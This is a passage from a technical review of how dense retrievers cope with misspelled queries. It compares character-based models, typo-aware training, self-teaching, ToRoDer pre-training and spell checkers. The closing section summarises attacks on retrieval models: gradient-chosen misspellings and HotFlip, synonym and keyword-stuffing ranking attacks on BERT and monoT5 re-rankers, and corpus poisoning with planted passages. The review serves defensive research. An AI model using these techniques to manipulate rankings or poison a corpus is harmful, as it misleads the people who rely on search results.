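One possible solution is to do without word pieces. CharacterBERT, a 2020 variant of BERT, builds a vector for each word from its characters. It looks up a stored vector for each character, uses a small convolutional network to combine the vectors of neighbouring characters, and merges the results into one vector for the word. The rest of the model works like BERT. "Infromation" therefore enters the main network as one vector instead of four, and most of the letter sequences used to build that vector also occur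 in "information".

Zhuang and Zuccon trained a dense retriever on CharacterBERT in the same way as their standard BERT retriever and compared the two:

| Test queries | Measure | BERT | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, correct spelling | MRR@10 | 0.325 | 0.327 |
| MS MARCO, synthetic typos | MRR@10 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| TREC 2019, synthetic typos | nDCG@10 | 0.298 | 0.355 |
| TREC 2020, synthetic typos | nDCG@10 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
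| AOL, real typos | nDCG@10 | 0.283 | 0.297 |

Replacing the tokenizer with CharacterBERT, which reads characters, reduced the loss from a typo on MS MARCO only from 58% to 51%. Tokenization, which Zhuang and Zuccon call the root cause, is therefore probably not the whole cause. A likely explanation is that reading characters lets the model give "infromation" and "information" similar vectors, but ordinary training never rewards it for doing so. Training both retrievers on misspelled queries increased CharacterBERT's lead on MS MARCO typos from 0.023 to 0.036.

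Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT added only about a millisecond per query, and CharacterBERT has slightly fewer parameters. But it has to encode the passages as well as the queries, since a retriever that used CharacterBERT for queries and BERT for passages did significantly worse. A search service that wants to switch would therefore have to re-encode its entire collection.

CANINE, another character-based model, treats every character as a separate piece. Tao and colleagues used the same method to train it and three word-piece models on sentence pairs. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on the sentence similarity test, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four models kept similar shares of their scores, so CANINE's advantage seems to come from how it handles characters. It still lost 30% of its score to the replaced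 characters, even though it has no tokenizer to break up the words.

A language model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, shows a similar advantage. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the model. Processing every byte separately would take much more computation, so the model groups bytes into longer patches before its main network processes them. On altered versions of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 8 points higher on average than a word-piece model trained on the same data. Only some of the alterations resembled typos, such as dropping 10% of the characters. Others put the whole text in capitals or added spaces between the letters.

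The byte-based model also did better on this test than Llama 3.1, a word-piece model trained on about 16 times as much data. On CUTE, a set of tasks that involve spelling and rearranging text, it beat both word-piece models by more than 25 points. When the task was to replace "a" with "m" in "page", it answered "pmge", while a Llama 3 model failed. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that word-piece models have difficulty learning about characters even from very large amounts of text.

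But retrievers that read word pieces can still do well on misspelled queries. The general-purpose retrievers that coped best with typos in Li and colleagues' MS MARCO tests are built on language models that read word pieces. They may have learned common misspellings from the huge amounts of web text in their training data. Li and colleagues consider this plausible but say their results don't establish it.

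### Which words matter most

The same kind of typo can be harmless in one word and ruin the results in another. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested a dense retriever with standard training on MS MARCO queries. They gave each eligible word a 20% chance of a typo and varied which words were eligible.

| Where typos could occur | MRR@10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.281 | |
| Any word | 0.151 | 46% |
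| Any word except stopwords | 0.118 | 58% |
| Phrases that also occur in the relevant passage | 0.105 | 63% |

The phrases in the last row are usually names. For the question "Who was the president of the united states during wwi?", the phrase is "president of the united states", which also occurs in the passage about Woodrow Wilson. Each eligible word had the same chance of a typo in every test, and the lower rows had fewer eligible words, so the larger losses there probably didn't come from more typos.

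Performance also fell as the misspelled word became rarer in the training queries. This helps explain why misspelled names are such a problem. The names in test queries often differ from those in training, while words like "where" and "was" appear in both.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured how much a word matters within its query by dividing its IDF, the rarity weight that BM25 uses, by the sum of the IDFs of all the words in the query. Suppose the words in "where was president lincoln born" have IDFs of 1, 1, 4, 7 and 4. "Lincoln" then accounts for 7/17, or 41%, of the total and "was" for 6%.

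In one experiment, removing the misspelled word from the query worked well when the word was unimportant. When the word was important, the standard retriever did better with the misspelling left in. A misspelled "Lincoln" therefore still helps the retriever, which fits the finding that word fragments keep part of the word's meaning.

Short queries are likely to suffer most because each word makes up more of the query. A typo that changes two or three pieces affects about 36% of a seven-piece query but about 13% of a twenty-piece one. A longer query is also more likely to contain other words that identify the subject. If someone misspells "Lincoln" in "lincoln birthplace", hardly anything useful is left, but the other words in "president lincoln civil war gettysburg address birthplace" still make it fairly clear who they mean.

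The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because the datasets that Li and colleagues compared differ in more than query length. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also measured smaller losses on Natural Questions, which has longer queries. The share of its questions with an answer in the first five passages fell from 67% to 50%. But this is a more forgiving measure than MRR@10, and their method put more typos into longer questions. Neither study varied query length alone.

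### How a typo differs from an FGSM perturbation

Swapping two letters looks like a small change to a reader, but it can change the model's input a lot. A typo leaves most of the query as it was and replaces one or more pieces, whereas FGSM, the one-step attack on images, moves every pixel slightly. The vocabulary contains nothing halfway between "information" and "in", so the input jumps from one stored vector to another, and no limit like ε keeps the jump small.

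Random pixel noise does little harm because it mostly cancels out, but random typos cut a standard dense retriever's score by about half.

The distance a typo moves the query vector is probably only part of the reason. Suppose the vectors for the correct and misspelled queries both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The typo has then moved the query by √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. With 768 dimensions, a move of that length in a random direction would typically shift the query by only 0.63 / √768, or about 0.02, along the line between any two passages.

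Misspelling "Sydney" removes some of the information in the query vector that distinguishes Sydney from other places. The same information separates the right passage from its closest competitors. If this is right, an accidental typo can move the query in a harmful direction rather than a random one, even though nobody calculated that direction. This would explain why typos in names do so much harm, although none of these studies measured the direction of the move.

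Parts of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument about images also apply to text. Small, well-aligned changes to the query vector add up, and a model's high scores on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones. Someone who searches for the most harmful change can do more damage than a random change would, though with text they have to choose among separate replacements instead of changing each feature slightly.

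A larger image gives FGSM more small changes to add up, whereas a longer query probably makes a single typo less harmful. A classifier can safely ignore pixel changes that are too small for an image file to record, but a retriever can't simply learn to ignore every one-letter change, because one letter can completely change a query's meaning, as with "apple" and "apply".

Li and colleagues tested a related idea from the theory of small, continuous changes. They calculated the average spectral norm of each retriever's weight matrices, which measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector. If this kind of sensitivity explained the typo losses, retrievers with larger norms should have lost more. The correlations were positive on all three datasets but weak, at 0.21 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. They suggest one possible reason, which is that the theory assumes continuous changes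 while text is discrete. With only seven retrievers, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Crowded embeddings and model size

Typo losses were much more closely related to how similar a retriever's passage vectors were to one another. Li and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passage vectors for each retriever. A high average means that the vectors point in similar directions even when the passages have little to do with each other. Across the seven retrievers, the correlation between this average and the loss from typos was 0.92 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on MS MARCO and 0.75 on HotpotQA.

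One or two unusual models can strongly affect a correlation based on only seven. The results for all three datasets come from the same seven models, so they are not independent confirmations. Li and colleagues left out Contriever, which had lost the most from typos on MS MARCO, because its scores also depend on the lengths of the vectors. The correlations are high enough to take seriously, but they don't show that crowding causes the losses.

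Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO with an extra penalty for passage vectors that were too similar. The vectors spread out as intended, and their average cosine similarity on FiQA fell from 0.80 to 0.14, while nDCG@10 on unaltered queries stayed at 35.5. But the retriever did not become consistently better at handling typos or other changes to the query. Li and colleagues therefore recommend treating crowded vectors as a warning sign, not as something to correct directly. They tested the penalty on only one small model, and a different kind of training might still help.

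The arithmetic of ranking suggests why spreading the vectors out may not be enough. In the toy example about Sydney, passage A's lead over passage B and the typo's change to that lead were both inner products with A − B. If A and B move further apart along the same line, both grow in the same proportion, so the typo still reverses the order.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family handled typos better. On Natural Questions, the loss from typos fell from 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Size helped less, and less consistently, when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the queries. However, ReasonEmbed, another Qwen3-based retriever, had large losses from typos, so size alone doesn't guarantee tolerance of them.

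## Which methods make retrieval tolerate typos?

The simplest repair is to give the retriever what MS MARCO lacks, which is training queries with typos.

### Typos in the training queries

In 2021, Zhuang and Zuccon trained a dense retriever using a form of data augmentation they call typo-aware training. Each time the model was given a query during training, there was a 50% chance that one word would be misspelled by one of five typo generators, chosen at random. The relevant passage and the rest of the training stayed the same.

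On misspelled MS MARCO queries, MRR@10 rose from 0.141 to 0.219 and recall@1000 from 0.712 to 0.857. On correctly spelled queries, MRR@10 went from 0.296 to 0.300, a difference that was not statistically significant. The loss in MRR@10 from typos therefore fell from 52.3% to 27.0%. (The 27.0% is from the paper's table. The text gives 24.3%, which is the table's figure for the standard retriever's loss of recall.) The same training reduced the re-ranker's loss from 34% to 23%.

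Typo-aware training adds almost no computation, because typos take very little to generate. But it removes only about half of the damage they cause, and most later methods try to make better use of the same misspelled queries.

### A contrastive loss in small numbers

Many dense retrievers train with a contrastive loss, which gets smaller as the relevant passage's score rises above those of the irrelevant ones:

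loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) )

Here s⁺ is the inner product of the query's vector with the relevant passage's vector, and the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the irrelevant passages. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1.

Suppose a retriever scores three passages for a query, and passage A is the relevant one:

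| Passage | Score, correct spelling | Share | Score, with a typo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (relevant) | 4 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.09 |

With the correct spelling, A's share is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84, and the loss is −log(0.84) = 0.17. With the typo, A's share is 7.4 / 30.2, or 0.24, and the loss is 1.41.

The gradient for each score is the passage's share minus its target, which is 1 for A and 0 for the others. For the misspelled query, training therefore pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.76, B's down with 0.67 and C's down with 0.09, so most of the downward push goes to B, which wrongly ranks first. Standard training skips this calculation because its data doesn't include the misspelled query.

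Real training uses many more irrelevant passages. In their 2022 follow-up, Zhuang and Zuccon compared each query with 127 of them. Seven came from BM25's top results for that query, and the other 120 belonged to other queries in the same batch.

### Matching the scores of the correct spelling

The labels used in typo-aware training identify the right passage but not how relevant the others are. MS MARCO usually labels only one passage per query as relevant, so the loss treats a nearly relevant passage the same as a useless one.

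Self-teaching, the method that Zhuang and Zuccon proposed in 2022, uses more of what the model already knows. The retriever usually does well on the correct spelling, so its own scores for that spelling can serve as the target for the misspelled version. Training works as follows:

1. Score the correctly spelled query against its candidate passages and convert the scores to shares, as in the table above.
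2. Misspell the query and do the same with the same passages.
3. Measure how far the two sets of shares differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ s′ · log(s′ / s), where s′ is a passage's share for the misspelled query and s its share for the correct one.
4. Add the ordinary contrastive loss for the correctly spelled query, because the KL divergence alone contains no information about which passage is relevant.

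In the example, the divergence is 0.24 · log(0.24 / 0.84) + 0.67 · log(0.67 / 0.11) + 0.09 · log(0.09 / 0.04), or about 0.94. It reaches zero only when the two columns of shares are the same. Typo-aware training would keep pushing A's share towards 1, while self-teaching stops at 0.84 and also pushes B and C back towards their original order.

When the program computes the gradient of the divergence, it treats the correct spelling's shares as fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the divergence by making its scores for the correct spelling worse. Zhuang and Zuccon found that keeping the shares fixed made training more stable and the results slightly better.

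Self-teaching raised the BERT retriever's MRR@10 on misspelled MS MARCO queries to 0.228, compared with 0.215 for typo-aware training and 0.136 for standard training. On correctly spelled queries, the retriever scored 0.331 with self-teaching and 0.325 without it. The best combination was self-teaching with CharacterBERT, which reads characters instead of word pieces. It scored 0.325 on correctly spelled queries and 0.263 on misspelled ones, a loss of 19%.

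The standard retriever's performance dropped more when a typo changed more word pieces, whereas CharacterBERT with self-teaching showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that the words BERT's tokenizer breaks into many pieces tend to be long, and a long word with one wrong letter still has many correct ones.

On the 60 real misspelled queries from AOL, CharacterBERT with self-teaching had an nDCG@10 of 0.473, compared with 0.283 for the standard BERT retriever. On the same queries with the spelling corrected, it scored slightly lower, 0.706 against 0.722. CharacterBERT with self-teaching would therefore have a higher average score once about 8% of queries contained typos, which is below most estimates for real searches. But with so few test queries, the advantage became statistically significant only when about 30% contained typos.

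### Aligning the query vectors

Self-teaching compares scores. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared the query vectors directly, also in 2022. They used the contrastive loss again, but with queries in place of passages:

loss = −log( exp(q · q′) / (exp(q · q′) + Σ exp(q · r)) )

Here q is the vector of the correctly spelled query, q′ is the vector of its misspelled version, and the sum runs over the vectors r of other queries. The loss falls as q′ moves closer to q and as the other queries move away. They added this to the ordinary passage loss with equal weight and tested it with and without typo-aware training. The MRR@10 on MS MARCO was as follows:

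| Training | Correct spelling | Typos in any word | Typos in phrases shared with the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.281 | 0.151 | 0.105 |
| Alignment only | 0.290 | 0.194 | 0.124 |
| Typo-aware only | 0.283 | 0.220 | 0.165 |
| Both | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.176 |

On its own, alignment helped less than typo-aware training, and combining the two added only 0.008 over typo-aware training for typos in any word. This is probably because the alignment loss never compares a misspelled query with a passage. It can bring q′ close to q, but the remaining difference may still move q′ away from the right passage and towards a wrong one.

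Even with both methods, the retriever lost 40% of its score when the typos were in the shared phrases, which are usually names. The combined method had its biggest advantage over the others when the misspelled word was rare in the training queries, but its performance still fell as the words became rarer.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's combined method must have recovered some of the meaning of misspelled words, rather than just learning to ignore them, because it did better at every level of word importance than a standard retriever that received the queries without those words.

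### Keeping different queries apart

How far a typo can move a query's vector without causing confusion depends on how close the vectors of other queries are. Suppose a typo in "lincoln birthplace" moves its vector by 0.3. The misspelled query is still clearly about Lincoln if the vector for "jackson birthplace" is 1.0 away, but the two are easy to confuse if it is only 0.2 away.

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, added a second task that pushes different queries apart. The model still has to pick the right passage for a query, but it also has to pick the right query for a passage. They combined this with self-teaching in both directions and called the result dual self-teaching:

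loss = (1 − β) · [(1 − γ) · C₁ + γ · C₂] + β · [(1 − σ) · K₁ + σ · K₂]

C₁ is the contrastive loss for choosing a passage given a query, and C₂ is the loss for choosing a query given a passage. K₁ and K₂ are the KL divergences between the model's probabilities for misspelled and correct queries in the same two directions, averaged over up to 40 misspellings of each query. The researchers tuned the weights β, γ and σ on a development set.

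Tasawong and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods under the same settings, so theirs is the fairest comparison of those methods. The table shows their results with BERT, measured by MRR@10 on MS MARCO and nDCG@10 on AOL.

| Training | MS MARCO, correct | MS MARCO, synthetic typos | AOL, corrected | AOL, real typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.682 | 0.276 |
| Typo-aware | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.682 | 0.398 |
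| Typo-aware with alignment | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.668 | 0.387 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.677 | 0.392 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.673 | 0.432 |

The largest gain comes from replacing standard training with typo-aware training. Alignment and self-teaching add about 0.01 on synthetic typos and nothing on real ones, though the 60 real queries are too few to detect a difference that small. Dual self-teaching adds more, and with CharacterBERT instead of BERT it reached 0.288 on synthetic typos and 0.529 on real ones.

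Only about half of the full method's advantage over self-teaching comes from the second task, choosing a query for a passage. When Tasawong and colleagues removed both of its terms but kept the 40 misspellings per query, the retriever scored 0.249. So going from one misspelling to 40 accounts for roughly the rise from 0.237 to 0.249, and the second task for the rise from 0.249 to 0.260. Ten misspellings per query gave most of the benefit of adding more. The full method scored 0.251 with one, 0.258 with ten and 0.260 with twenty. Using forty didn't raise the score further, but it lengthened training from 23 hours to 31.

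All of these methods reduce the loss on real typos less than the loss on synthetic ones. Dual self-teaching with BERT still loses 36% on the AOL queries, which have real typos, compared with 23% on MS MARCO, where the typos are synthetic. The training typos came from the same five generators as the synthetic test typos, so the synthetic results probably overstate how well the methods would work in use.

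### Several misspellings in one loss

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, pointed out that some of these losses use only one correct match at a time, even when the program has generated dozens of misspellings. Their multi-positive loss averages over all of them:

loss = −(1 / n) · Σ log( exp(q · qᵢ) / (exp(q · qᵢ) + Σ exp(q · r)) )

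The outer sum runs over n misspelled versions qᵢ of the query q, and the inner sum runs over the other queries r, as before. Suppose one misspelling has a share of 0.9 and another 0.3. Their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The second misspelling, with the larger loss, gets most of the correction in the same training step.

The gains were small where the earlier version already used typos. For vector alignment without typo-aware training, MRR@10 on misspelled queries rose from 0.170 to 0.178. For dual self-teaching, it rose from 0.259 to 0.261, and recall@1000 from 0.893 to 0.902.

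Applying the multi-positive loss to a retriever trained to match queries and passages in both directions produced a much larger gain, from 0.140 to 0.213. But the original retriever had trained only on correctly spelled queries, so most of this gain may come from adding typos to the training data, which typo-aware training also does, rather than from using several misspelled versions of a query at once.

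### Teaching spelling before retrieval

Developers build a retriever by taking a pretrained language model, such as BERT, and fine-tuning it on queries and passages. All the methods so far act on the fine-tuning. But BERT's pretraining text, mainly books and Wikipedia, is well edited, so the model gets little exposure to typos before fine-tuning.

Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, added a stage in between, which they call ToRoDer. It works in these steps:

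1. A program takes a passage, hides about 30% of the words and puts a typo in about another 30%.
2. An encoder, which is a full BERT model with 12 layers, reads the damaged text. It guesses the hidden words and produces one vector for the whole text.
3. A much smaller decoder with two layers receives this vector and a copy of the original text with both the hidden and the misspelled words blanked out. It has to fill in all the blanks with the correctly spelled words.
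4. The decoder is too weak to do this well from the remaining words, so it needs help from the vector. Training therefore rewards the encoder for packing the meaning of the misspelled words into that vector.
5. The developers discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder as a retriever.

A retriever compares exactly this kind of vector, so the exercise is close to what it will later have to do. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder with and without self-teaching, and compared it with an encoder that had gone through the same exercise without typos. The MRR@10 on MS MARCO was as follows:

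| Typos in pre-training | Self-teaching in fine-tuning | Correct spelling | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.378 | 0.198 |
| No | Yes | 0.374 | 0.274 |
| Yes | No | 0.377 | 0.330 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.377 | 0.351 |

Typos in pre-training helped more than self-teaching did, and the two together helped more than either alone. The decoder mattered less. When the researchers trained BERT to restore misspelled words without a decoder, it scored 0.317 on misspelled queries. Misspelling 10% of the words in pre-training was enough for most of the gain, with a score of 0.308 before self-teaching was added. Above 30%, the results on correctly spelled queries began to fall.

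Zhuang and colleagues then added two standard techniques unrelated to typos, training on harder irrelevant passages and having the retriever imitate a re-ranker. The finished model's MRR@10 was 0.408 on correctly spelled queries and 0.383 on queries with a typo, a loss of 6%. They report that its score on misspelled queries is 46% higher than that of CharacterBERT with self-teaching, but part of this gain comes from the standard techniques, which also improved its results on correct spellings. The loss from a typo, 6% against 19%, is a better measure of how well each method handles misspellings.

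The main disadvantage is the computing power required. The extra stage took 80,000 steps on eight A100 processors, while Zhuang and Zuccon's earlier retrievers trained in about a day on a single older processor. A company without that much computing power can still use an encoder that somebody else has pre-trained.

On the real typos from AOL, ToRoDer's nDCG@10 was 0.598, compared with 0.684 for the corrected queries. This 13% loss is about twice the loss on synthetic typos. About a quarter of the passages in its top ten for the misspelled queries had no relevance judgments, and the scoring counts these as irrelevant, so the true score may be higher.

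Zhuang and colleagues also had access to data from a large commercial search engine, with 31,719 test queries and about six real misspellings of each. This is far more evidence about real typos than the 60 AOL queries provide. The researchers trained two models on this company's queries using self-teaching, with either synthetic typos or typos that users had made. CoCondenser is a retriever with similar pre-training but no typos in it. The scores are MRR@10:

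| Model | Typos in fine-tuning | Correct spelling | Real typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCondenser | Synthetic | 0.835 | 0.619 |
| CoCondenser | Real | 0.835 | 0.656 |
| ToRoDer | Synthetic | 0.836 | 0.744 |
| ToRoDer | Real | 0.838 | 0.775 |

Training on real typos gave better scores than training on synthetic ones, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. When Zhuang and colleagues also repeated the pre-training on the company's passages and used all the fine-tuning stages, training on synthetic typos alone gave a score of 0.779. Developers therefore don't seem to need to collect real misspellings.

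However, these test queries may be easier than average. The researchers grouped misspellings if the company's spell checker had corrected them to the same query and the users who typed them had clicked on the same passage. The test would therefore have left out any typo that the spell checker couldn't correct or that kept the right passage out of the user's results.

### Training on worst-case changes

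All the methods so far use random typos, whereas adversarial training uses worst-case changes. *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval* (Lupart and Clinchant, 2023) investigated adversarial training as a complement to typo injection and more tolerant tokenizers.

FGSM can't change letters by small amounts, so researchers usually apply it to the embeddings of a text. The program looks up the stored vector of each word piece and applies the FGSM step to these vectors instead of to pixels. The model then trains on the altered vectors, which generally don't correspond to any word piece and so couldn't come from typed text.

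The toy example about Sydney shows what the training rewards. The query is (0.8, 0.6), the relevant passage A is (1, 0) and the competing passage B is (0, 1). For simplicity, suppose FGSM changes the finished query vector, not the vectors of the word pieces. With the contrastive loss, the worst change is then

−ε · sign(A − B)

and it reduces A's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute values of A − B. With ε = 0.1, the query moves to (0.7, 0.7) and A's lead falls from 0.2 to 0. If the program chose the two signs at random, the lead would stay the same half the time and grow to 0.4 a quarter of the time. To keep the loss low under FGSM, the model has to give A a bigger lead to start with.

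A bigger lead should help against any change that moves the query towards the wrong passage, including a typo. But it isn't guaranteed to be big enough for a typo, because typos replace whole word pieces and so usually exceed the limit ε.

Naver Labs Europe (2023) described FGSM as an "overlooked" way to make neural retrievers more robust. That is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that FGSM can replace typo-aware training. Neither Tasawong and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues included an FGSM-trained retriever in their comparisons, so we can't use their results to rank FGSM against the other methods.

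Typo-aware training trains the model on typos directly and adds almost no computation. FGSM needs an extra gradient computation for each training step, but it doesn't need a list of likely typos. The five typo generators suit English, and Tasawong and colleagues note that languages with other alphabets would need further work.

### Correcting the query before the search

A search service can also correct the spelling of a query before passing it to an unchanged retriever. Whether this works better than retraining depends mostly on the quality of the spell checker. In 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon tested pyspellchecker, a free rule-based program, and Microsoft's Bing spell checker, which learned from large amounts of search data. Zhuang and colleagues later compared ToRoDer with a combination of Bing's spell checker and SimLM, a retriever that does about as well as ToRoDer on correctly spelled queries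 but has no training on typos.

| System | MS MARCO, correct (MRR@10) | MS MARCO, synthetic typos (MRR@10) | AOL, real typos (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT retriever | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.283 |
| pyspellchecker, then standard BERT | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.475 |
| Bing spell checker, then standard BERT | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.716 |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.473 |
| Bing spell checker, then SimLM | 0.408 | 0.384 | 0.659 |
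| ToRoDer | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.598 |

Bing's spell checker repaired nearly all the damage from real typos and did almost no harm to correct queries. It clearly beat the methods that change only fine-tuning. ToRoDer matched it on synthetic typos and had a higher recall@1000, 0.978 against 0.960. On real typos, the spell checker with SimLM was ahead by 0.06, but the difference was not statistically significant. The spell checker may have an advantage there because it learned from real users' mistakes.

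The free spell checker, pyspellchecker, helped with typos but often changed words that were already correct. On correctly spelled MS MARCO queries, it reduced MRR@10 by 15%. Putting it in front of the standard retriever would therefore improve average MRR@10 only if more than about a third of queries contained typos. At a more realistic rate of 10%, the average would fall from 0.306 to 0.272.

Spell checkers are particularly risky for rare names, because a program that looks for a common word within one or two letters can easily mistake an unfamiliar product, drug or surname for an error. In "what is theraderm used for", a wrong correction would remove the only informative word before the query reached the retriever. A retriever trained on typos receives the original letters, but it doesn't handle rare names well either, as Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's results for misspelled names show. The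 comparisons of spell checkers don't report results for names separately, so we can't tell from them which approach does less harm.

Retraining the retriever simplifies maintenance, because the service runs one system instead of two. A service could also combine the approaches, using a cautious spell checker for the obvious errors and a typo-tolerant retriever for the rest. Neither of these studies tested that combination.

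Another option is to have a language model rewrite the query. It can use the surrounding words to correct "apply pie recipe" to "apple pie recipe", an error that a word-by-word spell checker would miss because "apply" is a correctly spelled word. But the model has to generate text before every search, which takes longer than encoding a query. It could also replace an unfamiliar name with a familiar one, or reword a query that needed no correction. Tests should therefore include correctly spelled queries with rare names, because misspelled queries alone would not have revealed the free spell checker's biggest failure.

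### Do retrievers built on language models still need this?

Researchers developed these training methods on BERT and models of about the same size. Many newer retrievers are far larger, and some already tolerate typos. In Li and colleagues' 2026 tests on MS MARCO, a typo reduced the nDCG@10 of the general-purpose retrievers built on models with seven or eight billion parameters by 6% to 12%.

ToRoDer's loss of 6% is at the lower end of that range, even though it has only about 110 million parameters. The comparison is rough, because the measures differ and ToRoDer was trained on MS MARCO with the same kinds of typo as in the test. Still, it suggests that targeted training can give a small retriever the tolerance to typos that a large one seems to get from its size and a huge amount of web text. This is useful for a service that has to encode millions of passages with little compute.

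The large general-purpose retrievers have much less to gain. If typos lower a retriever's score by 8% and training halves that loss, its score on misspelled queries rises by about 4%. If one query in ten contains a typo, the average score over all queries rises by only about 0.4%.

The methods look more promising for large retrievers with specialised training, such as DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which lost 27% to typos in the same tests. If ReasonEmbed lost some of its tolerance during its later training, misspelling half the queries in that training might preserve it, with almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and results from BERT don't show that it would work.

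## What can a deliberate attacker do to a retrieval system?

An attacker can change a query, edit documents already in the collection, or add new ones. Their access to the model also affects what they can achieve. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they see at most the model's outputs, and sometimes they know nothing about the model.

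### The most harmful typo

Spammers have long misspelled words so that filters miss them while people can still read the message. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, studied this kind of attack on models that label movie reviews as positive or negative. Their program could add, drop, swap or replace letters, but it did not change stopwords, short words, or the first or last letter of any word. It tried the allowed edits one after another until the model's label changed.

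A single edit chosen this way reduced a BERT model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. One edit was enough to change the model's answer on about half of the reviews it had classified correctly.

A random typo would do far less damage than one an attacker chooses if only a few of the possible edits work. Suppose a review allows 70 different edits and each has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model. A random typo fools it 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 70 has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%, chance of finding at least one that works. Real edits aren't independent, and Pruthi and colleagues' headline result doesn't include a comparison with random typos, so the example shows only how large the gap could be.

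Character-based retrievers handle accidental typos better, yet Pruthi and colleagues found that classifiers that use characters or word pieces were more vulnerable to attack than classifiers that use whole words. This is because a whole-word model replaces nearly every misspelling with the same "unknown word" symbol, so most edits have the same effect. A character-based model receives a different input for each edit, which gives the attacker more to choose from.

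The closest comparison in retrieval is a test by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, who put random typos in the phrases that a query shares with its relevant passage. Their standard retriever's recall@1000 on MS MARCO fell to 60%, compared with 74% when the typos could fall in any word. An attacker who could try a typo at every letter of those phrases would do at least as much damage. In practice, though, attackers usually control documents rather than queries.

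### How a gradient helps to choose words

FGSM moves every pixel slightly, which is impossible with words. HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, uses the gradient to compare possible replacements instead. Let e be the stored vector of a word piece in the document, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the document's score with respect to e. The replacement then changes the score by approximately

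(e′ − e) · g

Suppose e is (1, 0) and g is (0.3, 0.4). Replacing e with (2, 1) should raise the score by 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.7, while replacing it with (0, 1) should raise it by only 0.1, so the first replacement looks better.

FGSM and HotFlip both treat the model as linear around the current input and look for the allowed change that best aligns with the gradient. FGSM can change each pixel by any amount up to ε, while HotFlip can only swap in tokens from the vocabulary. Swapping a token is a large change, so the linear estimate is less reliable for text, and an attacker still has to check the actual score.

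BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 word pieces, so there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one piece in a passage of 50 pieces. Instead of testing each replacement, an attacker can estimate the effect of each one with a single gradient computation.

### Pushing a document up the ranking

PRADA, an early attack by Wu and colleagues on neural re-rankers, replaces important words in a document with synonyms so that the document keeps its meaning but scores higher for a chosen query. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) describes two later attacks that add text. PAT puts a few words at the beginning of the document, and IDEM has a language model write a sentence that connects the document to the query. None of the three attacks requires the target model's weights, because the attacker trains an imitation of the model and uses it to develop the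 attack.

In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of synonym attacks on 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they altered nine passages that ranked between 11th and 100th. A BERT re-ranker moved 92% of the altered passages up, and its MRR@10 fell from 0.383 to 0.323. The 92% includes passages that rose by a single place, so the 16% fall in MRR@10 is a better guide to what users would notice. BM25 moved 56% of its altered passages up, even though the attack had targeted BERT.

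Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, attacked monoT5, a re-ranker that reads the query and passage inside a fixed template and scores the passage by how likely the model is to output "true". They used a form of keyword stuffing, adding words from the template to the passage. This required neither an imitation model nor a chosen query.

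Putting the word "relevant" five times at the start of a passage made the base-sized monoT5 move 78% of passages up on the TREC 2019 queries, with an average gain of 64 places among 1,000 candidates. The largest version, with three billion parameters, moved passages down by about four places on average when the same word appeared once at a random position, but a different word raised them by 42 places, so size didn't protect it. Passages that already ranked near the top gained little, and the attack had no effect on BM25.

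### Planting passages

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues described an early corpus-poisoning attack. They used HotFlip to build passages whose vectors lay close to those of many queries at once. Building each passage was slow at first, taking about two hours for 50 word pieces on an A100 GPU.

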